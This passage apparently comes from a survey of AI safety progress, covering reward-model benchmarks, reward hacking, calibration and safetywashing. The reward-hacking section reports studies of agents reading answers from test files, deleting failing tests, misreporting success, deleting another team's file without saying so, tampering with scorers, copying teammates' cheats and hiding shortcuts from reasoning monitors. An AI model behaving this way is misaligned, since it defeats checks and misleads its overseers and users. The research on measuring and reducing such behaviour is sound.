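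*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them new ones from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Another part of the test uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model does not strongly prefer one right answer to another. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Scores on the two tests also matched less closely for outside models than for models the team had trained, which may mean that some developers had been tuning their models to the old test.

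RewardBench 2 scores predict some results much better than others. The team used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Malik and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Very low scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. They conclude that a good score is necessary for good training but "not sufficient".

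Better data raised the scores. One collection of comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another helped most with factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average than either alone, whichever language model the team started from. But because the scores levelled off in reinforcement learning, it is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to a finished chatbot.

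### Answers that a program can check

Unlike a reward model, a program that compares a solution with the known answer to a maths problem doesn't favour long answers, and its results don't become less reliable as the language model changes. But many checks cover only part of what people want. For example, code may pass all its tests only because somebody deleted the one that failed.

Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) reports many public examples of reasoning models exploiting such gaps since late 2024. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much this can distort a score by giving 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises in which the goal was to find a hidden string of text. The models passed the automatic check 41.5% of the time but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the remaining passes, they had looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's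 files.

The models cheated less when told to solve the exercises legitimately, and stricter warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest warning, and four cheated more under some warnings than with no warning. The cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test.

Cheating can also spread between AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), 33% of agents cheated on the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with no record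 of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat.

These experiments test finished models, and a model that cheats on a test was not necessarily rewarded for the same trick in training. But if a training task has a flaw that a model can exploit, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to exploit it. Nishimura-Gasparian points out that rewarding such exploits can also lead to unwanted behaviour on other tasks.

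### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents from different developers cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Cheating also includes tampering with the program that scores the task.

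The table combines figures from the tracker and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
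| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, so low rates are not limited to one model. Rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a developer's choices for each model matter a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests, attributing cheating largely to training techniques, "not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

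The institute's tests, which use hacking exercises, give less favorable results for the leading companies. AISI counts as cheating any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Those models are older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table and the tasks are different, so the gap between the two sets of results does not measure progress. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the language model that reviews the runs can miss cheating.

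Severe cases seem to be less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

Most of these figures rely on human reviewers or AI judges to detect gaming, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can record whether an agent used one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model may also find others.

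An attempt to reduce cheating can also hide it. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, such as AISI's, could then miss cheating it would otherwise have caught.

### Whether there has been a conceptual jump

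Checkable rewards are the strongest candidate for a breakthrough. They remove the learned imitation of human judgement, which fails under heavy optimization, so developers can train models much harder on problems with definite answers. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from this training.

Checkable rewards are not new, however. Video games supplied them before anyone trained deep networks on human comparisons. Most tasks still have no such score, and where a check exists, it can be as easy to exploit as a reward model, as the hacking exercises show. Checkable rewards have made a large practical difference, but mostly by avoiding the problem of learned rewards on some tasks.

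Gao and colleagues' experiment has a different kind of claim to being a breakthrough. It turned anecdotes about reward hacking into a curve that researchers could measure and predict, much as the min-max objective gave robustness research a well-defined problem. But the min-max objective also came with a training method that produced a new kind of network. No comparable method has followed from the over-optimisation curve, though developers can use it to estimate when to stop optimising and how little they would gain from extra data.

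Progress in preventing reward hacking has been incremental, probably without a conceptual jump. A rate of 0.8% suggests that the progress may be substantial, but it can't be measured in years because Gray Swan's tracker is new and the earlier studies used different tasks. It is also unclear how well the low rates will hold up on loopholes that the scenarios don't include. Many image defences looked strong until somebody tried an attack that their designers had not considered.

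## Calibration: making stated confidence match accuracy

People who rely on a model's answers rarely have time to check them all. For example, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) suggests sending a doctor only the medical images on which a classifier has low confidence. This is safe only if the classifier is well calibrated. If it is often wrong at 99% confidence, the doctor will never see those mistakes.

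### Measuring calibration

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 80% was the correct confidence. Researchers therefore sort many answers into groups with similar confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

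$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group (75%) and 22 of the second (55%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

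The model gets 67 answers right in all. If it had stated 67% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar case to show that a calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

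The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both abilities. It is the average of $(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The table compares three invented models that each get 67 of 100 answers right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers (45 right), 60% on 40 (22 right) | 0.11 | 0.23 |
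| 67% on all 100 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 25% on 40 (10 right) | 0 | 0.10 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best average score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule, so a useless forecast can get a perfect score. ECE also depends on how researchers group predictions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that ECE is still the most common measure of calibration in deep learning.

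### From weather forecasts to neural networks

Much of the theory of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid described a well-calibrated forecaster as one for whom it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, applies the same standard to classifiers. It turns a classifier's raw score $z$ into the probability $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose $a$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks, so the networks seemed at first not to need such a correction.

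Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, were surprised to find that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network of an older design, had an ECE of 4.85%. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate but usually overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53%.

The overconfidence was associated with several changes that had helped make networks more accurate. Networks were larger, and developers had mostly stopped using strong penalties on large connection weights. Guo and colleagues gave a plausible explanation, which they didn't claim to have proved. A network that already labels almost all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training.

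### Dividing by a temperature

Guo and colleagues found that a single number could correct most of this. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the scores for "cat", "dog" and "ship" are 4, 2 and 0, the network is 87% confident in "cat" when $T = 1$ and 67% confident when $T = 2$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the labels, so the network's accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples kept out of training, which takes a fraction of a second.

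| Data and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Photographs of birds, 50-layer network | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer network | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer network | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| News articles, small text network | 8.02% | 4.11% |

More complicated corrections rarely did better. When each class was given its own divisor, the divisors came out nearly equal, because the networks were mostly too confident by about the same factor everywhere. A method that could also mix the scores of different classes had so many parameters that it overfitted the held-out examples, and it raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.49%.

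Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, although physicists had long used the formula. For two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective way to correct a trained network's calibration.

### Averaging several networks

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it can't distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Deep ensembles can do this to some extent. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trained several networks on the same data from different random starting values, then averaged their probabilities. The networks' predictions tend to agree on familiar images, so the average stays confident. The predictions are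 more likely to disagree on unfamiliar images, which lowers the confidence of the average.

The team trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which no answer could be right. Larger ensembles were less confident about the letters. On ImageNet, averaging the predictions of five networks cut the error from 22.2% to 19.1% and the Brier score by 12%. Using ten networks instead of five reduced the Brier score by only about another 2%.

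Researchers had long combined models to improve accuracy, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believed they were the first to study how well ensembles of neural networks estimate uncertainty. Most work on uncertainty at the time used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each connection instead of one value. These have a stronger theoretical basis but are harder to build and slower to train. In most of the team's tests, ensembles matched or beat practical approximations to Bayesian neural networks, though they required training and running several networks instead of one.

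### When the data shift

Guo and colleagues tested their correction on the same kind of images they had used to choose the temperature. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the data change after the correction. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also randomly replaced some of the information in an advertising dataset used to predict clicks. The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions of each dataset.

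| Altered data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertising | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling reduced the median calibration error on the distorted ImageNet images by only about 30%, and it made calibration worse on the advertising data. A temperature that suits clear images is too low for blurred ones, because blurring lowers accuracy more than confidence.

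Ensembles stayed better calibrated on distorted images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't give the same benefit, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from their size. But the ensembles' calibration also worsened as the distortion increased. On the advertising data they had no advantage in ECE, though their Brier score was better.

### Better calibration from newer designs

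Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend seen in 2017, in which more accurate networks were worse calibrated, had not continued. Two of the newest designs, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. They remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling, and distorting the images harmed their calibration less.

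On ordinary images, the larger networks in most families had slightly higher calibration error, as Guo and colleagues had found, but on distorted images, larger networks were better calibrated.

More training data did not explain the improvement. For one network, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million images to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling unchanged at 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspected that network design was responsible. The vision transformer is adapted from a design made for language, so this gain in calibration came largely from work on another problem.

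### Language models before reward training

Language models were well calibrated at first. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested the early models BERT and RoBERTa on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both had low calibration error on data similar to their training data. On unfamiliar data, their error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older methods.

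*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect language models to be calibrated after their initial training. In that training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. This loss is a proper scoring rule. If the model were systematically overconfident, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, so training should make it less confident.

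In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed the options by letter, and calibration generally improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

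For open questions, the team had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability the model gave to "true" was poorly calibrated until the prompt included worked examples. It became more informative on short questions when the prompt also contained several of the model's other attempts at the question.

The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. To make the training data, they had each model answer every trivia question 30 times and counted how often it was right. The largest model predicted its success well on new trivia questions, with a Brier score of 0.151. On a task that involved guessing the last word of a passage, its predictions were far too low, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always stating 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training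 lowered that score to 0.108. Like temperature scaling, the predictor could be badly wrong on data unlike those used to fit it.

### What later training did

Kadavath and colleagues also examined a chatbot trained with human feedback, and its probabilities looked very badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training of this kind might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

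OpenAI reported a similar effect in 2023. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, as shown in OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

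Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%. In its initial training, the model scores best by outputting those probabilities. If a later stage rewards only right answers, the model scores best by always choosing the likelier answer, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. The probability then measures how often the model will choose the answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

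*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model. The original and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Unlike the objectives used to train the first two, DPO's is not a proper scoring rule. Writing out a chain of reasoning could also worsen calibration. The paper proposes that a model is calibrated when it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write, which is harder if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

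Later training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models, and found that further-trained versions had lower ECE than the originals at every size tested. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also depends on whether confidence is taken from a model's words or from its token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites work in which the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback was more reliable than their token probabilities.

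Researchers can also recover much of the lost calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues reduced the error with further training designed to do so. They argue that up to a point a model can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, but that beyond it developers must choose between lower ECE and higher accuracy. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses as a guide a small model that has had only the initial training. This cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% without labelled answers.

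### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues use calibration to explain why chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

After the initial training, a model that is calibrated, in the sense that it matches its training text, must make some errors. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other text, so it has to have seen the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list, but it would then no longer match the text it trained on.

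Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests don't reward this. They award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

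One proposal is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is instructed to answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, or 3 points for $t = 0.75$. At 80% confidence, answering earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, but at 70% it loses 0.2, so a model should answer only above the threshold. School exams have used such penalties for decades, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

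The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence comes from it. Human raters are another likely source. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices will pass that preference on to the language model. Better grading on public benchmarks would not fix this.

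### Putting calibration in the reward

Developers can also add calibration to the reward itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model reasons about a problem, answers it and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

$$z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is again 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81.

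The average reward is highest when the model gives its likeliest answer and states the true chance that it is right. If that chance is $p$ and the model states exactly $p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases with $p$. At $p = 0.6$, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6 and 0.2 if it claims certainty. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence avoids any penalty, but its reward is zero.

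Small changes to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and $z$ instead of its square, a model could lower its average penalty by overstating its confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 if the model stated 60%, but 0.40 if it claimed certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that two recently published rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they do not necessarily encourage good calibration. The theory needed to check whether a reward is a proper scoring rule dates largely from the 1960s and 1970s.

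Other versions follow the same principle. One treats confidence as a bet, so a confident answer gains a lot if it is right and loses a lot if it is wrong. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach to train a system for medical diagnosis. *RL-ARC* (2026) also takes into account the confidence a model states during its reasoning, before the final answer.

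As Minderer and colleagues note, a proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only for a perfectly trained model with unlimited data. The overconfident image networks of 2017 were also trained with a proper scoring rule. Using such a rule as a reward removes the incentive to overstate confidence, which improves on rewarding right answers alone, but developers still have to test the model's calibration on unfamiliar problems.

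### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and found that leading models were poorly calibrated on it. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that those two models were significantly better calibrated on the exam than earlier models. Scale Labs' public leaderboard shows each model's calibration error but ranks models by accuracy. The exam is one of the nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise for giving no credit for "I don't know".

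*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures calibration using the Brier score on 200 private questions. Of 15 leading models, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally scored better. Several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Two beat the human tester, but one person's score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

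*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict its own success on harder tasks. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each a probability of success and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. When a problem it settled is paired at random with one it didn't, the settled problem had the higher probability 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the model had already excluded problems it rated below 50%, the remaining ones were probably harder to rank than a random selection.

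Researchers have begun to do the same with agents. *Blind Spots* (2026) has a model read a programming task and estimate its chance of success five times before starting, then compares the average estimate with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job needs this kind of forecast more than a confidence figure after the agent finishes.

### How much of the gain lasted

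Temperature scaling was a sudden, large gain on a narrow problem. It removed 92% of the calibration error of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and anyone with a few thousand labelled images could apply it the same day. The gain cannot be measured in years of earlier progress, because the newer networks Guo and colleagues tested were worse calibrated than the older one.

It was not much of a conceptual advance, however. Platt had published a more general formula 18 years earlier. An even simpler method from 2001, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar past answers, reduced the same network's error to 2.66%. Guo and colleagues mainly contributed by noticing that networks had become overconfident and showing how easily this could be corrected. The reward with a Brier penalty likewise uses a scoring rule from 1950 to train language models.

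Unlike many image defences from the same years, the original temperature-scaling result was real, and it still holds for a fixed network used on familiar data. In practice, the network or the data often change. Ovadia and colleagues showed that the correction weakens when the data change. Later, reinforcement learning damaged the calibration that language models had gained from their initial training. Kadavath and colleagues repaired much of this damage in their chatbot by adjusting the temperature, but they first had to measure the problem again.

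Calibration figures from 2017 to 2026 don't form a single curve, because researchers have changed what they measure. The early figures describe the probabilities that classifiers gave to a fixed list of labels, while the recent ones mostly describe percentages that chatbots state in words, often about open-ended questions.

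## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No single number covers all seven cases, so the table lists the best candidate for a conceptual jump in each. "Wide use" means that researchers in the field generally adopted the idea or that a company applied it to a commercial model.

| Case | Best candidate | Date | Earlier work it rested on | Years to wide use | Size of discontinuity | Did the gain last? |
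|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image robustness | Min-max adversarial training | 2017 | Wald's objectives (from 1939), robust optimisation | About 2, in research | No earlier trend | Yes: 45.8% became 44.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Screening the chatbot's output separately | 2025 | Linear probes, combined classifiers | About 1, at Anthropic | Attack time up 40-fold in six months, no earlier trend | Partly: testers still break each version |
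| Tangled neurons | Superposition and sparse autoencoders | 2022–23 | Sparse coding (1996), compressed sensing | About 2 | No agreed metric | Partly |
| Activations into words | Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | Activation oracles, a similar proposal from 2023 | Too early | No agreed metric | Too early |
| Learning a reward | Human comparisons with deep networks | 2017 | Bradley-Terry model (1952), TAMER (2009) | 5 | No earlier trend | Yes |
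| Reward hacking | Checkable rewards | 2024 | Video game scores | About 1 | Not measured | Partly: models exploit gaps in the checks |
| Calibration | Temperature scaling | 2017 | Platt scaling (1999) | Usable the same day | 92% of one network's error, but the earlier trend was getting worse | On familiar data |

The discontinuity column has no figures in years because either nobody had agreed on a metric before the advance, or the metric had no steady upward trend to extend. The one long series, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, begins with the jump itself and has since moved in steps equal to a year or two of progress at most. The method works for ships and telegraphs, but it can't show whether progress in these fields came in jumps. Nor are the missing figures evidence that progress was smooth.

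Min-max training came three and a half years after researchers found the weakness in image classifiers, and the toy model of superposition came about six years after the first mention of polysemantic neurons. Once an idea worked, people usually adopted it within two years. Learning from human comparisons took longer because the large language models that made it famous didn't exist in 2017.

### How many jumps lasted

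None of the candidates in the table meets Mokyr's standard for a macroinvention, which is a radical idea with no clear forerunner. All of them had forerunners, and most had obvious ones.

A middle definition of a breakthrough allows forerunners but requires that the idea made possible something earlier methods could not do, and that the gain has at least partly survived other people's tests. Four ideas qualify: min-max training, learning from human comparisons, superposition with sparse autoencoders, and randomised smoothing, the 2019 voting method that proves a classifier's answer can't change if the input changes by less than some limit. Smoothing is missing from the table only because image robustness already has an entry. Superposition is the weakest of the four, since sparse autoencoders find readable features but don't reliably recover the features the model itself uses. If the whole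 gain had to last, superposition would not qualify, leaving three.

A loose definition includes any reframing or new combination that changed what people could do and that nobody has overturned. This adds natural language autoencoders, output screening, checkable rewards and temperature scaling, for a total of eight. Natural language autoencoders could still move up to the middle group once outsiders have tested them. The other three will probably stay where they are, because each mostly applied a known idea. The loose list also has no clear cutoff, since direct preference optimisation, deep ensembles and the over-optimisation curve could arguably be included too.

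The middle count seems the most useful. The strict count excludes the method behind ChatGPT, which is strange for a definition of a breakthrough, and the loose count depends too much on who is counting. The middle count still relies on judgements in hindsight, and the fields being judged attract attention partly because something notable happened in them.

### Old tools and unfinished work

For most of the candidates, researchers applied an old tool to a new problem. The Bradley-Terry formula was 65 years old when Christiano and colleagues used it. Wald began studying min-max objectives 78 years before Mądry and colleagues trained networks with one. Sparse coding was 27 years old when Anthropic's researchers adapted it to language models.

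Some of this is an artefact of hindsight, because almost any idea has an ancestor if someone searches for long enough. In several cases, the old tools had not worked sooner because they needed a better neural network. Min-max training fails on small networks, so it would have looked like a dead end to anyone who tried it only on those. Learning from human comparisons needed deep reinforcement learning, which was then a few years old. Natural language autoencoders are the weakest fit for this pattern of reusing old tools, because they are built from language models good enough to write explanations, and their closest relatives date from the 2020s.

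The jumps also opened lines of work that are still unfinished. Min-max training started at 44% robust accuracy, and seven years of additions raised it to 74%. Learning from human comparisons let developers train for qualities they couldn't specify, but it also led to reward hacking on a much larger scale. Work on superposition led to dictionaries of 30 million features, and researchers debated at length what the features were useful for. Temperature scaling is the exception because it nearly solved a narrow problem at once, though it left the harder problem of keeping a model calibrated when the data or the model changes.

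### Tests and overturned results

Reliable tests determined which methods survived in these fields, though nobody can measure whether they contributed as much as the new methods did. AutoAttack and RobustBench let researchers distinguish a real two-point gain from one that appeared only because the attack was weak, and most of the steady progress on CIFAR-10 dates from about the time they were released. Interpretability had no such test, and researchers spent more than a year improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders before a plain linear probe beat the autoencoders on a useful task.

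Learning from human comparisons fits this pattern least well. Its developers asked people which answer they preferred, and those preferences were convincing enough evidence that the method worked. The first widely used benchmark for reward models came out only after ChatGPT.

Overturned results are common but concentrated in adversarial robustness, where they include the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018, diffusion purification, and most published jailbreak defences. In the other fields, later work more often reduced the size of an announced advance than overturned it. Temperature scaling, for instance, reduced calibration error, but it helped less on blurred images.

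The difference probably comes from whether there is an attacker. A robustness claim covers every attack within some limit, including untried ones, so one successful attack can refute it, whereas a claim that people prefer one model's answers covers only the answers they saw. Learning from human comparisons is again the worst fit, because the companies that doubted the method turned out to be wrong.

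### A capability score for each model

Several of these advances relied heavily on AI research unrelated to safety. Training on pictures from image generators raised robust accuracy, and a network design made for language improved the calibration of image classifiers. If most safety progress comes about this way, safety researchers may be contributing less to it than the record suggests.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs of this in benchmark scores. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into one number per model:

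$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on benchmark $j$, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The weights $w_j$ are those of the first principal component, which spreads the models out as much as possible. The resulting score accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest.

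They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. If the safety ranking ran in exactly the opposite order, the correlation would be −1. For image models, the team used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

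As a reference point for a high correlation, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. They scored every measure so that a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark or attack | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
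| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Robustness, language | ANLI, fixed questions that fooled older models | 0.82 |
| Robustness, language | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Robustness, language | Jailbreaks found with gradients | −0.28 |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A, naturally difficult photographs | 0.98 |
| Robustness, images | Projected gradient descent | −0.42 |
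| Calibration, language | Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration, language | Calibration error | 0.20 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability, but scores on a few measures clearly fell as capability rose. For example, more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want (the correlation between capability and the safety score was −0.67).

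### What the correlations mean for each field

Whether robustness improves with capability depends on the kind of test. A fixed set of hard questions stops working as an attack once models improve, and becomes another capability benchmark. Against attacks aimed at models, capability gave no protection, and the more capable models did slightly worse. The results of AISI's attack competition were consistent with this. Developers therefore can't expect a better model to resist jailbreaks without separate work.

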